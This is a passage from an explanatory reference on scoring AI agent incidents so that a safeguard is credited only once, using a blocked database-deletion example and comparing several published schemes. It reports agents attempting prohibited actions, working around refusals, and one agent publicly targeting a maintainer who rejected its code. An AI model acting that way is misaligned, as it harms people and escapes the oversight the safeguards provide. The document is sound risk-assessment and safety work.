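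The guidance for the fuel sites also let owners claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system as a protection layer, however well they thought it worked. A company could set a similar limit for agent safeguards it hasn't tested. The permission check would then count as q = 0.1 until testing supported a lower value, and the forecast would be two deletions a year instead of one. Both forecasts are likelihood 4, so the limit wouldn't change the grade on the matrix in this case.

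### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the error probabilities of two successive safeguards can make failure seem very unlikely. In one of the fuel-tank studies, an operator read the tank's gauge and a second operator confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a failure probability of one in a million.

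Chambers and Pearson mainly object that the two people weren't independent. Colleagues at the same site share habits and training, and each may rely on the other to notice a mistake. The official guidance warned that a second person's check might not reduce the overall error probability much, or at all.

The effect of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Suppose two checks each have q = 0.05. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of attempts, or 0.25%. Now suppose a fifth of each check's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause accounts for 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of attempts. The other failures have a probability of 0.04 for each check and happen independently, so the total is

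0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116

or about 1.2%. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of deletions rises from 0.05 to 0.23, and the likelihood grade rises from 2 to 3. The fifth is an invented figure, but the result shows how little sharing it takes to undo most of the benefit of a second check.

A third check with the same weakness would barely help, lowering the total only to 0.01 + 0.04³, or about 1.01%, because the shared cause would still disable all three. The company would do better to remove the shared cause or choose a check that works differently.

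Two AI reviewers built on the same model might misjudge the same command. A permission check and a human reviewer could both rely on the agent's own description of what a command does. These shared causes are plausible, but measuring what share of failures they produce would require running both safeguards on the same commands and counting how often both miss.

Sometimes the event that starts the incident also disables a safeguard. Some fuel-tank studies started from a failure of the automatic gauge, then counted an alarm as a safeguard even though it depended on the same gauge and couldn't have worked. Similarly, suppose an agent can reach a production database only because a configuration file wrongly lists it as a test database. If the permission check consults the same file, it will allow the deletion. The grader should then treat the check as having failed instead of using its usual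 q of 0.05.

### When the agent tries again

Unlike a valve, an agent can respond to being blocked, so it matters whether "20 attempts a year" means 20 commands or 20 jobs in which the agent may issue several commands.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a way to calculate the difference. In its model, an agent makes up to K attempts. On each one it may complete the task properly, stop safely, cause an effect outside its permitted scope, or carry on. The chance of an out-of-scope effect on any attempt is a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries an out-of-scope action and b is the chance that the action takes effect. For a single blocking safeguard, b equals q.

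Write e for a × b and h for the total chance that an attempt ends the job in any of these ways. If neither changes from one attempt to the next, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

F = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose the agent issues a deletion command on every attempt, so that e = 0.05, and can make up to ten attempts per job. If it never stops safely, h is also 0.05 and F is 0.40, so twenty such jobs a year would cause about eight deletions. If it has a 45% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, h is 0.5 and F falls to 0.10, or about two deletions a year. An agent that always stopped safely after one refusal would cause about one deletion a year.

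The permission check is equally reliable in all three cases. Multiplying 20 jobs by 0.05 is right only for the agent that gives up at once. If the log counts individual commands instead of jobs, the total already includes the repeated attempts, so multiplying by q is correct.

Bouke warns that a and b depend on each other in practice. After a refusal, an agent may be less likely to try again, or may choose a command that is more likely to get through. The formula with constant values is therefore a rough guide. It mainly shows that the chance of harm per job can be high even when q per command is low.

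### Rates that already include the safeguard

Even a well-measured q can lead to double counting if the grader multiplies it by the wrong rate. Chambers and Pearson explain in their discussion of human error that historical error rates already reflect the measures in place when people recorded them, so lowering those rates again for the same measures would be "double counting of credit for the same factors".

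For the permission check, the correct calculation depends on what the company's log contains.

| What the log counts | Entries a year | How to get deletions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 20 | Multiply by q |
| Blocked attempts only | 19 | Multiply by q ÷ (1 − q) |
| Completed deletions only | 1 | Use the figure as it is |

Multiplying a count of completed deletions by q counts the check twice, as in the earlier forecast of one deletion every 20 years. Using a log of blocks has a milder problem, because the log leaves out the attempts that got through. With q = 0.05, multiplying 19 blocks by q gives 0.95 deletions instead of 1, which hardly matters. With q = 0.5, ten blocks a year would mean ten deletions, but multiplying by q would give only five.

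The rule applies only to counting the same safeguard twice, so adding a new one can still lower the forecast. If the company records one deletion a year with the check in place, then adds the human reviewer who misses one harmful command in ten, the forecast should fall to 0.1 a year. But that miss rate has to hold for the commands that get past the check. Those may be subtler, and a reviewer who catches nine in ten obvious deletions might catch far fewer of them.

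A published rate of agent accidents at other companies reflects the safeguards those companies had, which the publication may not describe. A company with similar safeguards should use the rate unchanged. One with weaker safeguards should raise it, but can only guess by how much unless it knows how likely the other companies' safeguards were to fail.

Analysts can also give the same extra credit in a less obvious way. In some fuel-tank studies, they used low staffing levels to justify a low probability that anyone would be near an explosion, then again to justify a low probability that the explosion would kill anyone. In an invented example, if someone is present in one case out of ten and an explosion kills half of those present, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An analyst who lowers the 0.5 to 0.05 because the site is usually empty gets 0.005, which is ten times too low.

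Chambers and Pearson recommend treating such factors as a sequence, with each probability depending on everything before it. The chance of death then becomes the chance of death *given* that someone is present and the vapour has exploded. For an agent incident, the grader can similarly ask how likely the reviewer is to miss a command that the permission check has already let through, which leaves no room to credit the check again.

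### The missing counts

To estimate q from past events, a grader needs to know how many harmful attempts the agent made and how many the safeguard blocked. Public reports on agents rarely provide these numbers. Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. The incident reports did not give the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one or the number that safeguards blocked.

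In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. Organisations mostly write incident reports after something gets past a safeguard, so this proportion doesn't measure how often safeguards fail. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many attempts the agents made, which is unknown for these incidents.

Evaluations should be better at distinguishing blocked attempts from successful ones, since the researchers control the environment and can log everything. Yet 79 of the 102 didn't make the distinction, 12 made it partly, and only 11 made it fully. Bouke counted an evaluation as making no distinction if it didn't mention one, so unpublished data may exist for some of the 79. A second reader agreed with the original coding on this kind of question only about three-quarters of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain, but even on the most generous reading,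 most evaluations left the distinction out.

Where researchers recorded both attempts and violations, how often runs with an attempt ended in a violation varied widely. In one evaluation, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so half of the runs with an attempt ended in a violation. In another, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, or 13% of those with an attempt. These are rates per run, from different environments with different safeguards, so a company can't use either as the q for its own permission check. The violation rate alone is also not enough to choose a repair, because a 41% rate could come from an agent that tries in every run against a fairly weak barrier or from one that tries in 41% of runs with no barrier.

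## What current AI incident schemes do with blocked actions

Most public schemes for classifying AI incidents can't count a safeguard twice, because they grade severity and have no likelihood axis. The drawback is that a blocked action usually gets a very low grade, or never enters the records at all. Schemes that combine several ratings can show more about a blocked action, but they are also more exposed to double counting. Four questions bring out the differences:

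1. Does the scheme grade actual or potential severity?
2. Does it have a likelihood axis?
3. Where does it record that a safeguard held?
4. Could one safeguard lower two fields?

### Grading only the harm that happened

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. The registry has no severity scale or risk score, but its "impact_realized" field is "true only when a real party suffered a real consequence". The field would almost certainly be marked false for both a blocked deletion and a researcher's demonstration that a deletion was possible.

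Other fields in the registry cover the kind of guardrail involved and whether anything bypassed it. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, says each record shows "whether a safeguard held". But for 390 of the 487 records, the public sources don't show how the controls performed. The coding rules treat this missing information as unknown, not as evidence that there was no guardrail. Kumar and colleagues therefore left control outcomes out of their statistics. They also warn that organisations seldom report controls that hold.

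The registry appears to be missing many blocked actions. Of its 202 records of attacks seen in the wild or failures with no attacker, only 23 (11%) involved no realised harm, whereas 19 of the agent's 20 attempts (95%) in the running example end without a deletion. Some of the registry's 23 may not be blocked actions, since an attempt can fail for other reasons.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. It covers 13 types of harm and grades each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Negligible "includes incidents with no reported harm of that type", so a blocked deletion gets the same grade as an event that could never have hurt anyone.

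A language model does the rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a version with two steps. The first step reads the reports and lists the harms, and the second rates the severity of those harms without the commentary in the original reports. Mylius separated the steps because the commentary had led to misclassifications. As a result, the second step probably never receives a sentence such as "the check stopped the deletion", since it doesn't describe a harm.

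The tracker's scale draws on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An older CSET scheme, listed in the AI Incident Database as *CSETv0*, treats near misses very differently. It defines "minor" harm as limited damage that "occurred or nearly occurred", and its "severe" level includes cases where people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A separate field records whether the event caused harm or was a near miss. The blocked deletion would probably be graded "moderate", the level for financial interests that were materially affected or nearly so, and marked as a "near miss". This comes close to grading potential severity while still recording the actual outcome.

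The word "nearly" is the weak point. Under these definitions, a grader who trusts the permission check could decide that the deletion did not nearly happen, and choose "negligible" because the check is reliable.

Kumar and colleagues note that CSET's later work still distinguishes realised harm from potential harm. That work doesn't grade the severity of either. CSET's 2023 framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, left severity for future editions. Mylius's tool added its own measurable severity criteria for rating the harm each incident caused.

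### Counting potential harm in some cases

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has four severity levels, which mix actual and potential harm.

| Level | Definition | Respond within |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent "caused or is actively causing harm" | 1 hour |
| P1 | Something bypassed a policy, with "potential for harm if unchecked" | 4 hours |
| P2 | The agent behaved abnormally, with "no confirmed harm" | 24 hours |
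| P3 | A governance setting is wrong, with "no user impact" | 1 week |

The blocked deletion fits P2, because the agent behaved abnormally but bypassed nothing and caused no confirmed harm. If the check had failed, the same command would have been a P0. Potential harm counts only at P1, after something has got past a safeguard. The level therefore depends on whether the check held, without accounting for how likely it is to hold next time.

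That is reasonable for setting response times, since a deletion in progress is more urgent than one a check has already stopped. But the level also determines what staff do about the agent. At P0 they shut it down and cut it off from the network. At P2 they open a ticket, correct the policy rule and schedule a fix for the next development sprint. An agent that tried to delete the production database every two or three weeks, and was blocked each time, could stay in service.

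Apart from the grade, the workflow has staff keep the record of policy decisions and human approvals for three years after an investigation ends. A company could count blocked actions from those records, but it would have to search separately for harmful commands that the check allowed.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes greater use of potential harm. It proposes a flowchart that ends in escalation to other countries, an alert or no action. The assessor first checks that AI played a causal role and that the event is in scope. Some events then trigger escalation immediately, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make the model work). For other events, the assessor grades the current harm and escalates at severity level 4 or 5. The assessor checks less severe events for spread across borders,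 irreversible harm and near misses.

One of their main findings supports grading potential severity. They argue that rules requiring confirmed harm will miss events such as weight theft until severe damage has spread, because the developer who sees the theft can't see what happens afterwards. They tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In some cases the realised severity was 2 or 3 while the potential severity was 4 or 5, so a severity gate based only on realised harm would have missed them.

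One of the two alerts covered a near miss. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. No safeguard blocked them, so an assessor has none to count when grading the incident.

The flowchart has no likelihood axis, but one safeguard can still affect several of its gates. Suppose a monitor stops an agent from copying a model's weights to an outside server. An assessor would correctly find that the immediate trigger doesn't apply, because no theft took place, and that the current harm is close to zero. Only the near-miss check could still flag the event, and it considers how adequate the controls were. The assessor could rate the potential harm as low because the monitor worked, then rate the controls as adequate because the monitor usually works. This would count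 the monitor twice, as can happen in a risk matrix, but the result would be "no action" instead of a low score.

### Valuing a stop in the agent's log

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not use severity bands. It estimates the risk of a change to an agent, such as a stricter safety gate, before a company makes it. The method builds on Kaplan and Garrick's triples of scenario, probability and outcome, and replays logged runs to find where the new gate would have acted differently.

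The company has to declare the value it assigns to a stopped run. In the experiments, a stopped run counts as a failed task, "keeps harm and cost accrued so far, and adds no later harm". The gate therefore gets credit only for preventing harm that would have come after it acted.

In their example, an agent takes four steps, and a monitor scores the steps 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for risk. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would stop the run at the third step, which would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. A log that records only that the run was harmful doesn't show whether the gate would have prevented the harm.

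In a test on 300 runs with harm recorded at each step, Zhao and colleagues could certify that the probability of harm under a stopping gate was at most 0.064. Without that record, they had to allow for the worse possibility, and the upper limit rose to 0.159.

They also measured what happens when a gate refuses a command but lets the agent try again. Counting each refusal as the end of the run gave a harm probability of about 0.245 for one gate and 0.100 for another. In live runs, the figures were 0.288 and 0.165. The company's limit in this test was 0.25, so the first gate would have been approved under the mistaken count even though it exceeded the limit in live runs. Real agents in this experiment found harmful ways to continue after a refusal, which Bouke had to assume in the model.

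The method estimates the probability of harm with the gate already in place, so there is no separate severity rating for the same gate to lower. Someone could still count the gate twice by multiplying the result by the gate's failure rate, as with a log of completed deletions. The experiments used one family of open-weight models, mostly in a sandbox. The models weren't trying to evade oversight, and harm was recorded only as yes or no. A company that cares about the size of a loss would have to include size in its own definition of loss.

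### Multiplying three factors

Some risk formulas add a third factor for how easily people can detect or control a hazard. The chip company NVIDIA uses one for its AI products. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the company's formula as

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

The individual ratings are

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

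Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2. The lowest possible score is 1 and the highest is 64. A hazard scores worse if it is frequent, permanent, sudden, hard to detect and random.

The formula leaves out the size of the loss, so a permanent, instantaneous loss of $100 has the same severity as one of $1,000,000. A team that wanted to distinguish a small deletion from a large one would have to do it outside the score.

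The third factor is also defined inconsistently. It is "controllability" in the written definition, meaning the hazard's "ability to be controlled or detected", but observability in the formula, where only detection and predictability are rated. If the factor includes control, a team could count a blocking safeguard twice, once there and once in likelihood.

NVIDIA's example template lists three controls on a model that could spread disinformation and assigns each to one factor, so none is counted twice. Blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, rate limiting slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. The score falls from 49 to 5. These numbers seem to be only illustrative, because no combination of the published ratings gives 49 (the nearest possible score is 48).

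The rest of the document makes it easy to credit one control in several places. It lists guardrails that reject harmful inputs as a way to reduce frequency. It also lists "detecting and blocking misuse attempts" as a way to slow the onset of a hazard, and cutting off access after detecting misuse as a way to shorten the hazard. A single monitor could do all these things, and most people would say it also makes the hazard easier to detect.

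Suppose a company uses the formula to score an agent that might delete the company's database. Deletions are frequent (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2), so the starting score is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. The company then adds a monitor that blocks most deletion commands, and its team lowers the frequency rating from "high" to "low".

| Credit given to the monitor | Likelihood | Severity | Observability | Score |
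|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 48 |
| Fewer deletions | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 24 |
| Also a slower onset | 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 15 |
| Also easier detection | 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 12.5 |

The correct score is 24. The remaining deletions are the ones the monitor missed, so they are still instantaneous and no easier to detect. Crediting the monitor three times roughly halves the score. A fourth credit, for shortening the hazard from permanent to transient, would lower it to 5.

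A scheme can credit a monitor a second time if the monitor has a second effect. If it also raised an alarm about deletions it failed to block, those deletions would be easier to detect, and a score of 2 × 4 × 2.5 = 20 would be fair.

Because the range for frequency is narrow, even the best blocking safeguard can lower it only from 4 to 1, which cuts the score by a factor of four. The permission check in the running example makes deletions 20 times rarer. A team that knows this may feel that the score undervalues its check, and it can easily lower the score further by also counting the check in the other factors.

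NVIDIA also gives each model a rating from MR1 to MR5 before the detailed assessment, and this rating largely leaves out safeguards. A perception module for a self-driving vehicle stays at MR3 even with perfect perception and backup systems. But restricting a model's use can lower the rating, for example from MR5 to MR4, where a business unit leader can approve the product instead of an independent committee. The same restriction can then improve the predictability rating in the detailed score. One restriction would therefore bring both a lower score and a lighter review, although the two results aren't multiplied together.

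This kind of check would be hard to run on many other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against established risk management practice. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The low scores were often because companies used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. If a framework gives no probability, nobody can tell whether a safeguard has already lowered it.

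### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Severity | Likelihood axis | Where a safeguard that held appears | Could one safeguard lower two fields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry (Kumar and colleagues) | Actual, yes or no | No | Guardrail and bypass fields, mostly unknown | No |
| Incident tracker (MIT) | Actual | No | No field for it | Only several types of harm, all of them severity |
| CSETv0 (AI Incident Database) | Actual or "nearly" | No | Near-miss field, without the reason | No |
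| Agent workflow (Microsoft) | Actual, or potential after a bypass | No | Policy and approval logs | No |
| Escalation flowchart (Gomez and colleagues) | Actual, then potential | No | Near-miss check | Yes, potential harm and adequacy of controls |
| AGENT-RISK (Zhao and colleagues) | Loss as the company defines it | No separate axis, but it estimates a probability | The step where the gate acts | Only if someone applies the failure rate again |
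| NVIDIA's formula (Simkin and colleagues) | Potential, without the size of the loss | Yes | List of controls and the factor each one lowers | Yes, up to all three factors |

None of these schemes' rules require counting a safeguard twice, but NVIDIA's formula and the escalation flowchart allow it, because neither has a rule against using one effect of a safeguard in two places. The formula is more vulnerable to this error because it multiplies its factors and its guidance lists similar controls under several of them. The registry, the tracker, CSETv0 and Microsoft's workflow avoid the error because they have no likelihood axis. AGENT-RISK avoids it by attaching every loss to a particular run, much as an event tree does.

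### A rejected pull request under two schemes

In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues used, a safeguard worked. An AI coding agent submitted a pull request (a proposed change to software), and the software's maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer on its own initiative and targeted them publicly. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or model.

The event contains two actions that need separate grades. The review stopped the proposed code, but nothing stopped the public attack. Calling the rejection a safeguard is also a judgement, because maintainers reject plenty of harmless code for ordinary reasons.

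Under Microsoft's workflow, the rejected code is at most a P2, since the agent bypassed nothing and the code did no confirmed harm. The attack is probably a P0, because it targeted a real person. The escalation flowchart's published result for the whole event is an alert, which implies that the current harm was below level 4. The rejected code alone would probably lead to no action.

Each of these grades depends on facts that the published description leaves open.

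| Open question | Effect under Microsoft's workflow | Effect under the escalation flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rejected code harmful? | None, as long as the agent bypassed nothing | Sets the potential severity of the near miss |
| How widely do people use the software? | None for the rejected code | Could raise the potential severity to 4 or 5 |
| How badly did the attack hurt the maintainer? | P0 if it did harm, otherwise P1 or P2 | Sets the current severity |
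| Did the agent's rules forbid the attack? | At least P1 if it bypassed them | Probably none |
| Could the agent target people elsewhere? | None | Affects the check on spread across borders |
| Who ran the agent? | Decides who would apply the workflow at all | Makes it harder to judge whether anyone had control |

The P0 and alert ratings are compatible because the two schemes serve different purposes. Microsoft's levels are for deciding how fast a company should respond to its own agent, while the flowchart is for deciding whether governments need to cooperate, which harm to one person rarely requires.

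The table also shows that in Microsoft's workflow, the maintainer's rejection of the code determines its grade, even if the code contained a serious attack. In the flowchart, an assessor could still raise the grade by working out what the code would have done. Neither scheme has a place to record how often this maintainer, or maintainers in general, would miss harmful code.

The incident also shows the risk of grading a blocked action on its own. The agent's harmful behaviour came after the maintainer rejected its code, and seems to have been a response to the rejection. A grader who closed the case when the code was rejected would have missed the only documented harm.

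### What severity alone can't express

A scheme without a likelihood axis can't show that a safeguard has improved. Suppose the company upgrades its permission check so that it misses one deletion command in 1,000 instead of one in 20. Expected deletions fall from one a year to one every 50 years, but every blocked command is still graded P2 in Microsoft's workflow and negligible in MIT's tracker.

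Like WorkSafe Saskatchewan's matrix, these schemes also do not measure how often an agent attempts a deletion. A company can count the entries, but it has to decide for itself what to infer from the count about the chance of a deletion.

Grades for actual harm also don't show whether luck prevented the harm. A deletion that failed only because of a misspelled database name would be negligible in the tracker, as would one that the check blocked, but their ERC scores would be very different.

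People may fill these gaps with their own likelihood rating, which can bring the error back. Suppose the company copies the tracker's grade for a blocked deletion into the severity column of its risk matrix, then enters the expected rate of deletions, one a year, in the likelihood column. The result is the mismatched pair (1, 4), which the tracker alone can't produce. Anyone who combines public incident grades with internal failure rates should first replace actual severity with potential severity.

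A survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, combines severity and likelihood in a way that is less prone to double counting. For each of 24 broad AI risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was over the next five years. They assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices, so the likelihoods already accounted for current safeguards. Because each likelihood was tied to a fixed level of harm, there was no separate severity rating for a safeguard to lower as well. The survey forecasts broad risks and doesn't grade incidents, but the same layout would work for a single deletion attempt. The level that covers a blocked attempt costing $100 would get 95 points, and the level that covers a $1,000,000 loss would get 5.

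## Writing and checking a form that credits each safeguard once

A company that already grades incidents on a risk matrix can keep the matrix and add a short form where graders record how they reached each rating. The form below has six fields, several of which come from existing practice. The layout, the rule of one axis per effect, and the three checks further down are this reference's own proposals, and nobody has tried them on AI agent incidents.

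| Field | What the grader writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | What the agent did, with no mention of a safeguard | Proposed here |
| 2. Actual severity | The harm the event caused | Rail and military aviation scoring |
| 3. Outcome | One sentence giving the harm, and its cost, if the blocking safeguards had failed | Talbot's risk statements and HB 436 |
| 4. Potential severity | The severity band of the outcome in field 3 | Rail and military aviation scoring |
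| 5. Likelihood | How many times a year the outcome in field 3 happens, with the calculation | HB 436 and the FAA's definition of likelihood |
| 6. Safeguards | A row for each effect of each safeguard: name, effect, the one axis credited, evidence | Proposed here, though NVIDIA's template also assigns each control to one factor |

Fields 4 and 5 both describe the sentence in field 3, which makes it harder to write a mismatched pair by accident. Field 2 is not used in the grade. Staff need it for other purposes, such as deciding how urgently to respond, and a grader who can write "$100" there may be less tempted to enter it as the potential severity.

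One form covers a class of similar attempts, such as every command this agent issues to delete the customer database. The likelihood is then a yearly rate. When the agent tries again, staff update the count instead of starting a new form. They should start a new form after a change of model, tools or permissions, because the old rate may no longer apply.

### The blocked deletion, filled in wrongly and rightly

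| Field | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The check blocked a deletion command | The agent issued a command to delete the customer database |
| Actual severity | 1 ($100 of staff time) | 1 ($100 of staff time) |
| Outcome | No data lost, some staff time spent | The company loses its customer database, at a cost of $1,000,000 |
| Potential severity | 1 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 4 (deletions happen once a year) | 4 (20 attempts × 0.05 = 1 deletion a year) |
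| Safeguard | Permission check | Permission check |
| Effect | Prevented the loss and makes deletions rare | Stops 19 in 20 deletion commands before they run |
| Axis credited | Both | Likelihood |
| Evidence | It worked | A year's log with 19 commands blocked and one let through |
| Grade | (1, 4) | (5, 4) |

Most of the wrong version is true. The company lost only $100 of staff time, and the check does make deletions rare. The mistake starts in the first field, where the grader describes the block instead of the command. The grader then records the outcome and severity of the block but the likelihood of a deletion.

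A reviewer can spot the error here from the word "both", but a grader who knows the rule could write "likelihood" in that row and still leave the severity at 1. The reviewer therefore has to check the figures as well as the wording.

### Three checks

The quickest check is to grade the incident again as if the safeguard were absent. The reviewer assumes that the permission check lets every command through, so the agent deletes the database 20 times a year at $1,000,000 each time. The right grade moves from (5, 4) to (5, 5), so only the likelihood rating changes. The mismatched pair moves from (1, 4) to (5, 5), so both ratings change. If the form lists one effect for a safeguard but removing it changes both ratings, the grader has counted it twice.

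Comparing the figures is safer than comparing the bands. Suppose the check misses half of all attempts, and a grader makes the averaged error by pairing the average loss per attempt, $500,050, with ten deletions a year. The entry is (4, 5) with the check and (5, 5) without it, so only the severity band changes and the entry seems to pass. The error is visible in the figures because both change when the check is removed, with the loss rising to $1,000,000 and the rate doubling to 20 a year.

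As another check, the reviewer reads the outcome sentence and asks how often that exact outcome happens. The reviewer should answer from the log if there is one, without looking at the grader's calculation. "The company loses its customer database" happens once a year, which matches likelihood 4. "The check blocks a command, at a cost of $100" happens 19 times a year, so its likelihood should be 5, and the 4 in the mismatched pair must be the likelihood of a different outcome.

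The last check is to multiply the severity in dollars by the yearly rate and compare the result with the event tree's total, which is $1,001,900 a year in this example. The correct entry gives $1,000,000 a year, and the $1,900 difference is the cost of the blocks.

A larger gap needs an explanation even when the inputs are guesses. If the grade and the tree use the same guesses, uncertainty about them can't make the two results differ.

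The next table applies the checks to six ways of filling in the form.

| Entry | Grade | Ratings that change without the check | How often the stated outcome happens | Loss a year (the tree gives $1,001,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion: $1,000,000, once a year | (5, 4) | Likelihood | Once, as entered | $1,000,000 |
| An average attempt: $50,095, 20 a year | (3, 5) | Severity | 20 times, as entered | $1,001,900 |
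| Mismatched pair: $100, once a year | (1, 4) | Both: fails | 19 times: fails | $100: fails |
| Averaged error: $50,095, once a year | (3, 4) | Both: fails | 20 times: fails | $50,095: fails |
| Blocks only: $100, 19 a year | (1, 5) | Severity | 19 times, as entered | $1,900: fails |
| Check applied twice to the rate: $1,000,000, 0.05 a year | (5, 2) | Likelihood | Once: fails | $50,000: fails |

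The entry for blocks alone passes two of the checks because what it includes is accurate. Only the comparison with the tree shows that the grader has left out the deletion.

The last row shows the error of multiplying a count of completed deletions by the check's failure probability. The tree may not help here, because a grader who mistakes the one completed deletion for one attempt could build the tree on that figure too. The tree would then give $50,095 a year, almost the same as the entry. Asking how often deletions happen still exposes the error, because the log records one a year.

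Removing the safeguard is worth doing first because it needs no event tree and shows which safeguard was counted twice, although it catches nothing in this table that the other checks miss.

None of the checks can detect a bad estimate. If the true failure probability is 0.2 and everyone believes it is 0.05, an entry can pass all three checks and still underestimate the number of deletions by a factor of four.

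### Safeguards with two effects

A safeguard that makes harm both rarer and milder will change both ratings when the reviewer removes it, even if the grader did nothing wrong. The reviewer can avoid mistaking this for double counting by removing one effect at a time.

For example, with the narrow, expiring credentials described earlier, the company expects a $100,000 loss 0.5 times a year, which is graded (4, 3).

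| What the reviewer removes | Loss | Times a year | Grade | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | 0.5 | (4, 3) | |
| The expiry | $100,000 | 1 | (4, 4) | Likelihood |
| The narrow scope | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | (5, 3) | Severity |
| Both | $1,000,000 | 1 | (5, 4) | Both |

The credentials pass because each effect changes only one rating. They take two rows on the form, one crediting the expiry in likelihood and one crediting the scope in severity.

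A grader could try to justify double counting the permission check in the same way, with one row for "kept the loss to $100" and another for "makes deletions rare". To prevent this, a row credited in severity should state how severe the harm is when the action gets through, which the permission check doesn't change.

### Forms that score harm and barriers separately

The closest published design comes from British rail. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, ran the project *Development of a Common Event Risk Scoring Method (T1121)* in 2017 and 2018 so that senior managers could compare the risk of different types of event. After the review of 26 methods mentioned earlier, Smith and his colleagues at DNV chose to develop the type in which the grader imagines the event escalating. Their score combines the potential consequences with the effectiveness of the barriers, and also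 takes account of the actual consequences.

This keeps the barriers out of both severity ratings, so a grader who follows it shouldn't count a safeguard twice. It leaves out frequency, because each score describes one event. As with ERC, adding up the scores can show a trend but not how many deletions to expect next year.

Australia's military uses a similar design. Under the Defence Flight Safety Bureau's fact sheet *Classification of Aviation Event* (March 2025), staff grade actual injury, actual aircraft damage and potential risk separately. The highest of the three grades becomes the overall class, from A (worst) to D, so limited potential risk can't lower the class of an event that did real damage.

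The grader works out the potential risk by answering two questions much like ERC's. The instructions are unusually clear that probability belongs in the second answer, which is about the remaining controls. But under the same instructions, the grader should choose "No Consequence" as the first answer if it was "extremely unlikely" that the event could have escalated. A good control may be the reason escalation was unlikely, so the same control can lower both answers.

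Suppose a company treats the loss of its database as catastrophic and rates the permission check as "mostly effective". The Defence Flight Safety Bureau's grid then gives class C, medium risk. A grader who decides that the check made escalation extremely unlikely would choose "No Consequence" and get class D, very low risk. The form needs only a small change to prevent this. The grader should judge how likely escalation would have been without the blocking controls.

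### Forms that merge or drop an axis

WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Serious incident and fatality prevention model* replaces likelihood with the strength of the controls, which it ranks by type. Eliminating the hazard ranks highest, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective equipment and, last, no controls. The ranking depends mainly on how far a worker's actions can defeat the control. This criterion transfers well to AI agents, since a permission list that the agent can edit is much weaker than one it can't.

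Ranking controls by type is quick and needs no failure data, but it loses a lot of detail. A permission check would probably count as an engineering control whether it missed one command in 20 or one in 1,000. The grader also considers only the highest-ranking control in place, so adding a human reviewer, an administrative control, wouldn't change the grade even though it would cut expected deletions to a tenth. For the same reason, a company with a permission check might get no credit for a tested backup.

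The UK Ministry of Defence's reporting form goes further and merges everything into one rating, *Perceived Severity*. "High" means that few or no remaining barriers could credibly have prevented a death or significant injury. "Medium" means that the barriers are weak or can be missed, "low" that they appear adequate, and "negligible" that the event had no readily conceivable way to cause such harm. Reporters must not allow for luck, and if the outcome could have been worse in another common situation, such as a different phase of flight, they score that higher risk.

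A single rating is easy to fill in straight after a frightening event, and without a second axis, the reporter can't credit the barriers twice. But the rating doesn't show how large the loss could have been. If a company adapted the form to financial harm, a blocked $20,000 deletion and a blocked $1,000,000 deletion could both be rated "low" because the same check stopped them.

The name can also mislead anyone who reuses the data. This "severity" already accounts for the barriers, so a risk manager who copies it into the severity column of a matrix and then lowers the likelihood for the same barriers counts them twice.

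American electricity companies use named categories instead of scores. In the *Safety Classification & Learning Model* from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), a trade association, the grader answers yes-or-no questions: was high energy present, was there a high-energy incident, was anyone seriously injured, and was a direct control present? The power company Vistra's guide to the model, *SCL Model & Energy-Based Safety (2026 Update)* (2026), defines "capacity" as a high-energy event without a serious injury in which a direct control was in place and working. Without such a control, the same event is a "potential serious injury or fatality".

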